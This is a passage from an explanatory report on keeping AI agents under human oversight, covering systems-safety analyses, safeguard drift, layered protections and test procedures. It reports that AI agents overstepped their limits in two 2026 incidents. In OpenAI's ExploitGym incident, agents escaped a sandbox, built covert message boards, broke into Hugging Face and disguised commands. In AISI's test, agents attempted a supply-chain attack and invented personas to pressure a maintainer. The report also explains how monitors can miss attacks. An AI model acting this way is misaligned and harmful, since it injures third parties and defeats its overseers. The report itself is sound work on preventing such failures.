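Mylius applied STPA to an imagined AI company whose agent has access to secret code and may try to leak it. The team in charge can shut the agent down, and this command can go wrong in all four ways. The team might not use it during a leak, use it when there is no leak, use it too late, or keep the agent switched off long after dealing with the problem. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) suggests that errors of timing and duration could be particularly hard to overcome because people and AI systems can act at very different speeds.

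STPA identifies what could go wrong but doesn't estimate how often it will. According to the handbook, its four types of unsafe command are provably complete, but an analyst can still overlook a command or a situation in which it does harm.

### A developer reconstructed from public documents

An outsider can do some of this analysis without access to the company. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026) examines how the companies that build the most capable AI models oversee the coding agents they use internally. These agents can change the company's own software, possibly including the software that trains and tests later models. The researchers looked at how people could lose the ability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt those changes in time to prevent serious harm.

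The group didn't study a particular company. It put together a generic one from public material, mainly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with the relevant laws. It then applied three methods:

- Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, or STECA, treats the published safety policies as an early design for the organisation and checks whether anything is missing from it.
- STPA looks for commands that could be unsafe.
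- The Functional Resonance Analysis Method, or FRAM, looks at how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to harm even if nothing fails.

STECA produced a model with 15 controllers and 21 control relationships, and identified about 50 points where the published design seemed incomplete or inconsistent. Four tasks had no publicly named owner: maintaining the policy on what the model may access; assessing catastrophic risk and writing the quarterly summaries; pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops; and reporting safety incidents to the regulator. California's SB 53 requires developers to report such incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat.

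The study also found that a named officer can approve a model for temporary internal use before a full audit is complete, but that nobody has the matching power to withdraw it. The second claim may be slightly overstated, because the study's table gives the same officer a general power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. Still, there is clearly no account of who would withdraw a model already in use, or what information would prompt them to do so.

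Using STPA, the study identified delay as one way oversight can fail. In its main example, a safety team shuts down an agent only after it has produced something harmful. Approval procedures may hold the team up, or the warning may sit in a queue or get lost among routine data. If automated systems have picked up the harmful output by the time the team acts, stopping the agent doesn't undo the damage.

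FRAM produced the most useful findings for designing oversight. One is that monitors can lag behind a new model. A company tunes its monitoring to its current model's behaviour, and when it switches to a new model, the behaviour changes suddenly while the monitoring stays the same. Unlike most weakening of safeguards, this happens on a known date, so a company can test the monitor on the new model before switching.

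Another design decision is to have the agent submit its code with an explanation of what the code does and why. A reviewer who reads the explanation before or alongside the code is likely to check whether the two match, rather than work out independently what the code does. The study argues that this happens even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time, though it doesn't measure the size of the effect. A similar problem can develop more slowly in the tests, because as agents write more of a company's code, tests and documentation, their systematic mistakes become part of the standard by which people judge the agents' later work.

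Longer tasks also weaken oversight. In the reconstructed company, people check an agent's work at certain points in a task, so the number of actions between checks grows with the length of the task. Suppose an agent takes ten actions a minute and a human reviews every task, but checks only the final result. That policy would allow 50 unchecked actions in a five-minute task and 4,800 in an eight-hour task.

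A company may have someone responsible for a task without naming that person publicly. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this, and they present their results as illustrations rather than findings about any real developer. However, Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that two of the tasks without a publicly named owner correspond to legal duties, so outsiders can reasonably expect to be able to check who performs them. An assessor should ask the company about each gap. For example, a well-run company can quickly answer who could withdraw a model tonight and how that person would know to do so.

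FRAM is also limited here because analysts are supposed to use it while observing people at work, and this group had only descriptions of how the work should go. The method assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. For the STPA part, the group used one instance of a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios and another to sort them into about 30 types. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI-assisted safety tools of this kind and finds hazards in the tools, such as a model call that nobody logs or a report sent out with unresolved errors. The scenarios are therefore best treated as candidates for someone with inside knowledge to check, which is how the group describes them.

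### A checklist of weakening decisions

Most decisions that weaken oversight have sensible motives. The checklist below includes several from Carlucci and colleagues, such as the lingering exceptions, the trimmed alert rules and the outdated monitor. It also includes others that weaken a control loop in a similar way.

| Decision | Usual motive | Link it cuts | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
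| Loosen a guardrail | It gets in the way of a test or a customer's request | The barrier that stops harm before it reaches a reviewer | The current setting differs from the approved one and has no end date |
| Leave a permission exception standing | An agent needed access for one urgent job | The security lead's limit on what agents can reach | The exception is older than the job it was for |
| Trim the alert rules | A rule has only ever raised false alarms | The warning to the reviewer | Alerts fall while the number of sessions doesn't |
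| Remove the second reviewer | The two reviewers nearly always agree | The independent check on the first reviewer | The only justification is a high rate of agreement |
| Shorten the logs | Storage is expensive, or the logs contain private data | The evidence for later audits | Logs expire before the next audit, or investigations end for lack of data |
| Batch the approvals | Reviewers want fewer interruptions | The connection between one decision and one action | Dozens of approvals carry the same time stamp |
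| Change the model but not the monitor | The new model is ready and the monitor isn't | The match between the alerts and the agent's behaviour | The model is newer than the monitor's last test |
| Show the agent's explanation first | Reviews go faster | The reviewer's independent judgment | Review notes repeat the agent's wording |

An assessor can check most of these signs from settings, logs and dates without judging anyone's competence. The signs justify further questions, but they don't prove that oversight has weakened, because alerts may fall when the agents improve and a firm may have to shorten its logs to comply with privacy law. The next section separately covers guardrails that a firm loosens for a test.

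A second reviewer can seem unnecessary when she nearly always agrees with the first, even if she stops harmful requests that the first one misses. Suppose that five of 1,000 requests are harmful, and that the first reviewer stops three of them while the second stops all five. If they otherwise make the same decisions, they agree in 998 cases, or 99.8%, but without the second reviewer, two of the five harmful requests would go through. Before removing her, the firm should look at the cases in which the reviewers disagreed rather than at how often they agreed.

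Deleting an alert rule can also be the right decision, since fewer false alarms may leave reviewers more attention for real ones. But a rule that has never caught anything may be useless, or it may guard against something rare and disastrous, and its record of false alarms can't show which. Before deleting it, the engineer could stage the kind of case it is meant to catch and see whether anything else raises an alert.

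### Drift

Drift is the gradual weakening of safeguards through changes that each seem reasonable. Carlucci and colleagues describe how it might happen over weeks or months. Permission exceptions accumulate, someone removes monitoring rules that haven't caught anything, and the review requirements stay the same while the amount of code grows. These changes tend to go in the same direction because they respond to the same pressures: the wish to get more done, fatigue from alerts, and growing trust in the agents.

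People's standards can also drift. If a reviewer has seen the same odd behaviour 50 times and it was always harmless, she will probably give less thought to the 51st case. This isn't irrational, but a long quiet period can make reviewers less likely to notice the first real problem.

Suppose the invented firm's reviewers stop 95% of harmful transfers in January. Over the year the firm makes five changes, and each causes the reviewers to miss one in twenty of the harmful transfers they would otherwise have stopped. The first change lowers the rate from 95% to about 90%, which may seem acceptable in exchange for faster service. After all five, the rate is about 74%. If the firm staged 100 harmful transfers before and after each change, it would usually be unable to distinguish such a small drop from chance. It would be much more likely to detect the decline if it compared December with January.

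So reviewers need to compare each change with the original design, not only with last month's. Ordinary approval procedures don't do this. At the invented developer, code reviewers judge one change at a time, and no publicly named person is responsible for the policies that the safeguards enforce. The developer could assign one person to review the combined effect of all changes, with the authority to reverse some of them. It could also make exceptions expire automatically unless someone decides to keep them.

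Carlucci and colleagues suggest figures that would help reveal drift: the number and age of permission exceptions, the time from an alert to an intervention, the volume of agents' work relative to what reviewers can handle, and the quality of a sample of reviews. They propose that companies publish only summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence, because the details might help an attacker.

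### Layers of protection

A firm that finds a weak point often adds another safeguard. The University of York's 2024 white paper *AI Guardrails* examines whether the popular idea of guardrails is too simple, and draws on safety engineering for more specific ways to control AI risks.

Safety engineers usually think in terms of layers of protection, so that if one layer fails another may still prevent the harm. They also rank the layers. Removing the hazard comes first, followed by reducing it, then by barriers that work without human attention, and only then by procedures and vigilance. At the invented firm, the ranking might look like this:

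1. Remove the agents' ability to send files outside the firm.
2. If they need that ability, let them send only one customer's record at a time.
3. Block any address that isn't on an approved list.
4. Ask a reviewer to watch for suspicious transfers.

Vigilance ranks low because the reviewer has to be alert every time. An agent that can't send files can't leak them that way, however tired the reviewer is. If it can send files, the reviewer has to notice the bad transfer among thousands of good ones, which gets harder through the day as approval fatigue sets in. The one-record limit helps even if every later layer fails, because a mistake exposes one customer rather than 4,000.

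But removing a hazard often means removing something useful. For example, an agent that can't send customers their own data is less useful to those who want it. An agent with very general tasks may also need abilities that are dangerous in some situations. Human oversight is most defensible for the risk that remains after the firm has taken the higher steps as far as it reasonably can, and much harder to defend if the firm chose it because a reviewer was cheaper than changing the software.

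### When layers fail together

As with the two reviewers of a biometric match, extra layers help much less if they make the same mistakes. If the firm's filter, AI monitor and human reviewer each miss 10% of harmful transfers, and their misses are independent, all three will miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of those transfers, or one in 1,000.

Now suppose that in 5% of harmful transfers the agent has compressed the file in a way that hides its contents. All three layers depend on seeing the contents, so all three miss these transfers. In the remaining 95%, each layer misses about 5.3% independently, which keeps its overall miss rate at 10%. The chance that all three miss a transfer is now:

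0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

That is about one in 20, or 50 times worse than the first calculation, although each layer still catches 90% when the firm tests it on its own. A fourth layer that also depended on seeing the contents would barely help. A rule that blocked every file the firm couldn't read would remove this shared cause of failure.

The STPA handbook describes a real case of this kind. An aircraft's ventilation system was supposed to carry smoke away from the cabin if a battery malfunctioned. But when a battery did malfunction, it also shut down the unit that powered the ventilation system, so the system's valves couldn't move.

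There are many ways for AI oversight measures to fail from a shared cause. Carlucci and colleagues warn that an AI monitor may have the same blind spots as the agent it watches, and that a language model reviewing another model's code may miss the same mistakes. In their fictional company, one set of policies also determines the agent's permissions, the alert thresholds and the review requirements, so a single outdated policy could weaken all three. The company's monitor and reviewer might also both rely on the agent's own account of its actions.

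An assessor can look for shared causes by checking whether any two layers depend on the same thing, such as a model, log, explanation or manager. She can also run the same 100 staged transfers through every layer separately, including those an earlier layer would have blocked. If each of the three layers misses ten and their misses are independent, she should expect no transfer to get past all three. If five do, she can then look for what those five have in common.

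## Testing with safeguards switched off: what failed and what should replace them

Companies sometimes remove a layer of protection on purpose to run a test. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was using to develop a self-driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat in the driver's seat, in theory ready to take over. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019), the operator had spent about a third of the drive looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

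The NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause, but it also examined what could have prevented the death. The car, a Volvo, came with a system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes if she doesn't respond. Uber had set its test cars to switch this system off whenever Uber's own software was driving. Both companies thought the two systems couldn't run together, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritize conflicting commands.

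That was a reasonable motive, but Uber's software could not do everything that the Volvo system did. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it registered an emergency. It then waited one second for the operator to act, a delay meant to prevent hard braking for false alarms. By then braking could no longer prevent the crash, and the designers had decided against emergency braking that would only make a crash less severe, so the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

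Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of how the woman might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-enacted the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy. According to the NTSB, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

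The software relied on the operator in the last second before the crash, but Uber had weakened that safeguard too. Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each test car. One watched the road, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made the recording simpler and gave both jobs to one person, which let it put more cars on the road. A camera filmed the operator, but managers rarely looked at the video, and usually only after someone had reported a problem, even though they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in under a year. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's video before the crash.

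When Uber resumed testing on public roads that December, it left the Volvo system on. Uber had changed the frequency of its own radars and agreed with Volvo which braking command should take priority. The technical conflict that had justified removing the system took less than nine months to solve. Uber also put a second person back in the car and fitted a camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

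### Why evaluators loosen guardrails

Uber switched off the Volvo system because it got in the way. People who test the capabilities of AI models have a stronger reason to switch off safeguards, because safeguards can hide what they want to measure. Suppose a model refuses all 100 tasks in a hacking test. It scores zero, the same as a model that tries all 100 and fails. But a skilled model that refuses may become dangerous as soon as someone bypasses its refusals or steals a copy, while an incompetent one does not. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to loosen the refusals and switch off the filters that block such requests.

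There is a good case for testing models with their safeguards switched off, because developers use the results to decide what protection a model needs before its release. Testing only with the safeguards on would avoid some risk, but developers would have to guess how much harm the safeguards were preventing. However, in these tests the evaluator asks the model to do something dangerous, gives it the tools and removes the usual restraints, often in a research system that fewer people watch because it has no customers.

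Every guardrail an evaluator removes therefore needs a compensating safeguard, and someone has to prove before the test begins that the safeguard is running. Uber already had a camera pointing at its operator, which could have made up for much of what it lost by removing the second person if anyone had been watching the footage.

A guardrail that is switched off for a test can be replaced by a different kind of safeguard. An evaluator who wants a model to attempt attacks has to turn off the filter that blocks them, but she can seal the network so that the attacks reach nobody. She can also keep safeguards that don't interfere with the test. For example, a monitor that checks the agent's logs and alerts a person doesn't affect the score unless that person steps in.

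### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. ExploitGym measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI published its account six weeks later in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

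OpenAI had intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they found flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software. They used the service to exchange messages and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face using exposed passwords and further flaws. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. This went on for days without anyone at OpenAI stopping them.

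Part of the answer is that the test lacked most of the protections around OpenAI's commercial products. It had no classifiers (automated filters) to detect and block dangerous hacking requests, and no system prompts, or standing instructions, telling the model to stay within bounds. It also ran without "auto-review", an OpenAI feature in which a second model checks any action that needs special permission before the agent takes it.

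Only the classifiers clearly had to be switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company runs ExploitGym without them to estimate a model's maximum ability. The instructions are a harder case, since an agent that is more careful about its boundaries may also be more cautious in doing the task. Auto-review might have interrupted some legitimate attacks on the test's own targets, but its purpose is close to what the situation needed, which was a check on agents that try to gain powers they shouldn't have.

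OpenAI's failure to run chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations is the hardest omission to defend. The company already used these automated monitors to read agents' reasoning in many of its training runs and in most of its internal use of coding agents. They can run in the background, so the usual excuse for removing a guardrail doesn't apply. The company says it had concentrated its monitoring on coding rather than research workloads. Apparently it never decided to switch the monitors off for the test but simply hadn't extended them to it.

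OpenAI had a compensating safeguard, a sandbox meant to isolate the agents, and had tested it. But the agents escaped by combining several previously unknown flaws, and after that no safeguard monitored what they were trying to do. The company still had its general security alerts and the people who responded to them.

### Five chances to notice

Those people had several opportunities to find out what was happening:

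| Date in 2026 | What people saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders handling the July incident were still unaware of the message board |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using an internal service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
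| 5 July | After the service broke down, responders found signs that an intruder had administrator-level control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, closed the known routes, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the same internal service | OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and on 20 July connected them to the break-in |

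Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. Different people were responsible for each failure. On 27 June, the responders knew about the message board and were looking at the right evaluation, but they let it continue. On 5 July, the leaders in charge were willing to act and shut down the service that day. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had causal power but lacked epistemic access. They repaired what looked like a security hole, and the rebuild incidentally erased the message board. By 8 July, the agents had reached the internet by another route and set up a new board.

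OpenAI needed somebody who knew about both the observation from May and the investigation from June, and who could refuse to restart the tests until the agents' behaviour was explained. Better alarms alone would not have solved the problem.

The alert of 19 July came six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended. The agents had by then turned to OpenAI's own research systems, and their activity there set off the alert. It reached OpenAI just after noon UTC, and according to the technical report's timeline, the agents were still extending their access more than four hours later. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have learned of its part in the attack from Hugging Face, whose own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's server.

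### Would the missing safeguards have worked?

OpenAI thinks that its ordinary protections would have made a large difference. To support this, it built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI reports that the rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and its harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps.

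The technical report repeats this figure in one passage. Another passage describes a similar drop, to less than 1% of the original rate, but with the harness and prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and calls the experiments preliminary. OpenAI may have tested both set-ups or described one result in two ways. In either case, the wording "can drop" does not mean that the rate usually falls by that much.

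Such a drop might not have prevented the incident. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven. This estimate is crude because the agents drew one another in. With so few inclined to leave their task, the message board might never have started, though the main board began with a single agent asking for help. Instructions to stay within bounds therefore seem well worth keeping in a test, as long as someone is still monitoring the agents.

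OpenAI also says that its present chain-of-thought monitors, had they been running, would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is believable because the agents often wrote down exactly what they were doing, which even a fairly simple monitor could have detected. One agent reasoned that the group was attacking a third party with a leaked password and that this was "arguably unauthorized".

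But OpenAI made the claim about the monitors it had after the incident. During its investigation, it improved their recall (the share of harmful cases they flag) for the kinds of behaviour it had just discovered. The July version might not have done as well, and the new version might not do as well on behaviour nobody has seen before. Replaying a known attack also reveals little about false alarms. If the monitors had also flagged thousands of harmless runs that week, the important warning might have waited in a queue.

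The claim also depends on whether the people who received the warning would have acted on it. On 27 June they received one, traced it correctly and let the run continue. They might have responded the same way to an alert two weeks later unless OpenAI had also changed the rules for stopping a test.

An independent investigation could have tested these claims, but the one that took place, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), had a different purpose. Two of the three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI. The company did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models and could remove non-public information from their report.

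Wijk and colleagues confirm the scale of the incident, counting about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 that joined the attack. But they looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's response process, its planned remedies and the earlier incidents in training were outside their remit, and they had not seen its report before it came out. The figure of 100, the extra day's warning and the account of who knew what in May and June therefore rest on OpenAI's word. The investigators' own findings are also limited, because they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse over a thousand very long transcripts.

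The two accounts emphasize different motives for the attack, and the difference matters for anyone designing a monitor. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions online as a primary cause. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI also mentions this motive but gives it less weight. A monitor that looked only for stolen answers could miss an agent that was studying the scorer.

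The accounts also bear on whether the records that monitors read are reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had made one command look like another in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. According to the OpenAI technical report, none of the tampering that the company observed affected the logs its monitors see. Both can be true if the monitors read a separate record that the agents cannot alter. Any firm that uses such monitors should confirm that they read a record of this kind.

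By late August, OpenAI required chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). For models in its newer Astra class, the requirement covers all tool use. Staff now receive serious alerts around the clock and should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The blocking classifiers stay off in tests of hacking ability.

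This is a sensible exchange because the new guardrail, unlike the one it replaces, wouldn't distort the measurement. OpenAI also says it is adding automated checks that regularly test whether its controls work, which at least partly meets the need for proof. The new monitors' effectiveness will still depend on their coverage and recall in practice.

### A test with the internet left on

Four days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, agents in a British government test also began acting against outsiders. *Incident Report*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the test. AISI, which tests advanced models before their release, had set agents a hacking challenge inside simulated networks and run it 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

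Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 went outside the test in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. That rate may be a poor guide to other settings, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. That agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

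These agents could reach the internet without escaping, because AISI had given them access so that they could download tools and the test would resemble a real attack. AISI had also switched off the developers' classifiers, as its agreements with the developers allow, and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In another example of drift, AISI had, by its own account, judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

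Nobody had built monitoring to watch the evaluation as it ran. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers leaving a test machine. The evaluation team started checking within minutes, and within about an hour AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. That response was faster and more decisive than OpenAI's handling of the June alert, but the activity had begun on 25 July and gone unnoticed at AISI for up to three days. A firm that reports only the time from alert to shutdown can make its oversight look much quicker than it was.

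Meanwhile, strangers did some of the overseeing. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public grew suspicious of it and opened it in a secure environment designed for malicious software. AISI admits that the margin between success and failure was narrow in several cases and that human vigilance made the difference. But AISI hadn't appointed any of these vigilant people, so it can't count on them next time.

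OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access, while AISI's sandbox held and AISI had chosen to allow that access. In both cases, oversight was weak because the organisation had removed the classifiers and was not running a monitor designed to watch the test. Ordinary security tools eventually detected the side effects.

Impossible or apparently impossible tasks contributed to both incidents. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Faulty instructions led some of AISI's agents to conclude wrongly that they could only succeed by going beyond the intended task. This can't be the whole explanation, because other agents misbehaved despite having what they needed to solve the task properly. Still, checking that a test has a legitimate solution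 takes little effort and removes one reason for an agent to look for illegitimate ones.

In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* also reports, citing METR, that Anthropic agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks.

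### A procedure to follow before the test

Suppose the invented firm wants to know what its agents would do if a hostile email told them to export customer records. With the safeguards on, the agents would probably refuse or the filter would block the file, so the firm would learn little about what an attacker could achieve if both failed. It therefore plans a test with some of the safeguards switched off.

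**Step 1 is to list the safeguards that are off.** Someone should start with every safeguard that protects the agents' normal work and check whether each is on in the test system. If the evaluators only list what they disabled, they will miss any safeguard that was never connected, such as OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors. The list should also say why each safeguard is off, and any that wouldn't affect the result should be turned back on.

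**Step 2.** Each safeguard that stays off gets its own replacement. Running the test in a sandbox is not enough to replace them all, because a single flaw in the sandbox would then leave the test with no working safeguard in place of any that were switched off.

**Step 3: prove that it works.** Before the test, someone triggers each safeguard in the exact system where the agents will run. For the invented firm, the results of the first three steps might look like this:

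| What is off | Reason | Replacement | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents' refusals | They would hide what the agents can do | Invented customer records instead of real ones | A tester uses an agent's account to search for a real customer and finds nothing |
| The filter on outgoing files | It would block the transfer the firm wants to observe | A separate network rule that lets files reach only a dummy mail server | A tester sends a harmless file to an outside address, and it doesn't arrive |
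| Alerts to the reviewers on shift | Staged attacks would flood their queue | An observer who watches only the test | A tester stages a transfer, and the observer notices and halts the session |
| The AI monitor | None: nobody had connected it to the test system | The same monitor, now connected | A tester plants a suspicious instruction, and the alert reaches the observer |

The network rule has to sit on equipment that the agents can't reach, or they may be able to change it. A successful trial shows that a safeguard is connected, but not how often it will work or whether a more capable agent could get past it. OpenAI's sandbox had also passed its tests. For the worst outcomes, the firm should therefore have at least two replacement safeguards that wouldn't fail for the same reason. Here, an agent that got round the network rule could send only made-up records.

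**Step 4: set stop conditions.** The firm writes down in advance what will end the test. The conditions might include an agent contacting an address outside the test, exchanging messages with an agent it should have no information about, or trying to alter its logs. The test should also stop if a compensating safeguard stops reporting, since the people running the test would no longer know whether they were protected. With such a list, the staff on call on 27 June would not have had to decide on the spot whether a message board was serious enough to stop the test.

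Stopping conditions that are too sensitive will interrupt the test unnecessarily, which wastes time and computing. That is usually acceptable, because the firm can repeat a test but can't undo a break-in at another company. The firm also needs a condition for restarting the test. OpenAI closed the holes it had found and resumed after two days, without understanding why the agents had been looking for holes. A better condition would require the firm to explain the behaviour as well as close the holes.

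The agents also need a way to stop. The firm can tell them which systems and people are off limits and let them report that a task is impossible without being scored lower. OpenAI is now training its models to do this. An instruction won't stop every agent, but if one ignores it, the observer has a clear reason to halt the test.

**Step 5 is to assign an owner.** One named person receives every report about the test, however minor, and can stop the test or refuse to restart it without asking anyone. A deputy has the same powers when the owner is asleep. At OpenAI, one team knew about the observation from May and another knew about the finding from June, but the leaders who dealt with the July incident didn't know about either.

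The owner's success shouldn't depend on finishing the test quickly. Before the crash in Tempe, the head of operations at Uber's self-driving division also had the duties of a safety manager. The decision to use one operator per car was operational and let the company run more cars. A dedicated safety manager might have asked what would replace the second operator's monitoring.

**Step 6: restore and confirm.** After the test, the owner switches each item listed in step 1 back on and repeats a trial for it in the normal system. At the invented firm, one trial would be to send a file of fake records to an unapproved address and check that the filter stops it. The owner must also remove the new network rule and the test accounts, unless someone decides to keep them.

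As part of the clean-up, the firm also has to search for files, accounts and passwords that the agents created, including any outside its own network, because later agents can use them. During AISI's test, one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. At OpenAI, agents built on a different model recovered material from an earlier intrusion and used it to regain administrator access. The agents should not handle real customers' records again until the owner has signed off both the search and the trials.

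## Measuring what the monitoring covers

After the test, the invented firm puts its agents back to work and turns their monitor back on. The agents' activity will probably grow faster than the firm's capacity to review it, since adding an agent is much cheaper than hiring a reviewer. Even at the current volume, spending one minute on each session would take about 208 people. The firm can cope by reviewing only a sample of sessions, reviewing them later, raising the threshold for an alert, or having another model read them.

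By the spring of 2026, even Anthropic, which builds AI models, was producing training environments (the tasks and scoring systems it uses to train them) faster than it could vet them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), automated checks flagged faulty environments, but a person had to judge each flag, and faults appeared faster than the company could fix them. In April it froze all changes for roughly a month and rebuilt the process. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only once they worked properly. The invented firm could hardly stop for a month, because its customers would be waiting for answers.

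### Four measures

Each way of stretching a monitor weakens something different, so the firm needs several measures:

- Monitoring coverage is the share of the agents' activity that any monitor, human or automated, examines. Sampling lowers it.
- Recall is the share of the harmful sessions examined that the monitor flags. Raising the alert threshold usually lowers it.
- The false alarm rate is the share of the harmless sessions examined that the monitor wrongly flags. A higher threshold lowers this too, which is why firms are tempted to raise it.
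- Delay is the time between a harmful action and the end of a person's review of it. It grows when reviewers wait for sessions to finish or have a long queue.

Coverage is the easiest property to measure because the firm only has to count the sessions that passed through the monitor, without knowing which were harmful. For the same reason, coverage alone is little evidence that the monitor works. A monitor that examined every session but never raised an alert would have 100% coverage without stopping any harmful sessions.

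The meaning of a coverage percentage also depends on what the total includes. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI was monitoring about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic in the first half of 2026. But that traffic didn't include the company's July evaluations, in which agents broke into Hugging Face. An assessor who is given such a figure should ask what the firm left out of the total.

### The chance of catching harm in time

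To stop a harmful session, the monitor has to examine it and flag it, and a person has to finish reviewing it before the harm happens. The chance of all this is:

chance of catching it in time = coverage × recall × chance that review ends before the harm

Suppose the invented firm's monitor examines 99.9% of sessions and flags 80% of the harmful ones it examines, and that reviewers finish in time for 30% of those. Then the chance is:

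0.999 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 0.24

So the firm could truthfully advertise 99.9% coverage while catching only about 24% of harmful sessions in time. Its oversight claim requires 95%.

The formula also helps the firm decide what to improve. Raising coverage to 100% would barely change the result. Raising recall to 95% would bring it to only 28%, whereas finishing 90% of reviews in time would bring it to 72%. To reach 95% overall, the firm would need, for example, about 98.3% each for coverage, recall and reviews finished in time.

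The calculation assumes that the monitor is as likely to examine a harmful session as a harmless one. At 99.9% coverage, the firm leaves 100 sessions a day unexamined. Suppose these all run on an old tool that nobody connected to the monitor, and that five of the day's ten harmful sessions are among them. The monitor then examines only half of the harmful sessions, and the chance of catching one in time falls to 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 12%, even though coverage is still 99.9%.

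It also assumes that a reviewer who finishes in time recognises the harm and can halt the session, which won't always be true. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed flags on faulty training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The 24% is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

Late detection still has some value because it tells the firm that records have left, so it can warn the customers and look for the cause. The firm's monitor flags about eight of the ten harmful sessions, but reviewers reach only two or three of them in time. The firm should report both the share flagged and the share reached in time, but only the second figure, 24%, measures whether its oversight prevents harm.

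### What the alerts cost

Recall and delay are connected, because every alert takes up some of a reviewer's time. Suppose that ten of the firm's 100,000 daily sessions are harmful and that the monitor has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 0.5%. For simplicity, assume that it examines them all:

- Real alerts: 10 × 0.8 = 8
- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.005 ≈ 500
- Total: about 508 alerts a day

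With a false alarm rate of 0.5%, over 98% of the alerts are false, because harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one. Reviewing the alerts takes about 51 hours a day at six minutes each. If the firm has four reviewers working eight-hour shifts, about 19 hours' worth of alerts will be left over each day, and a real one may be among them.

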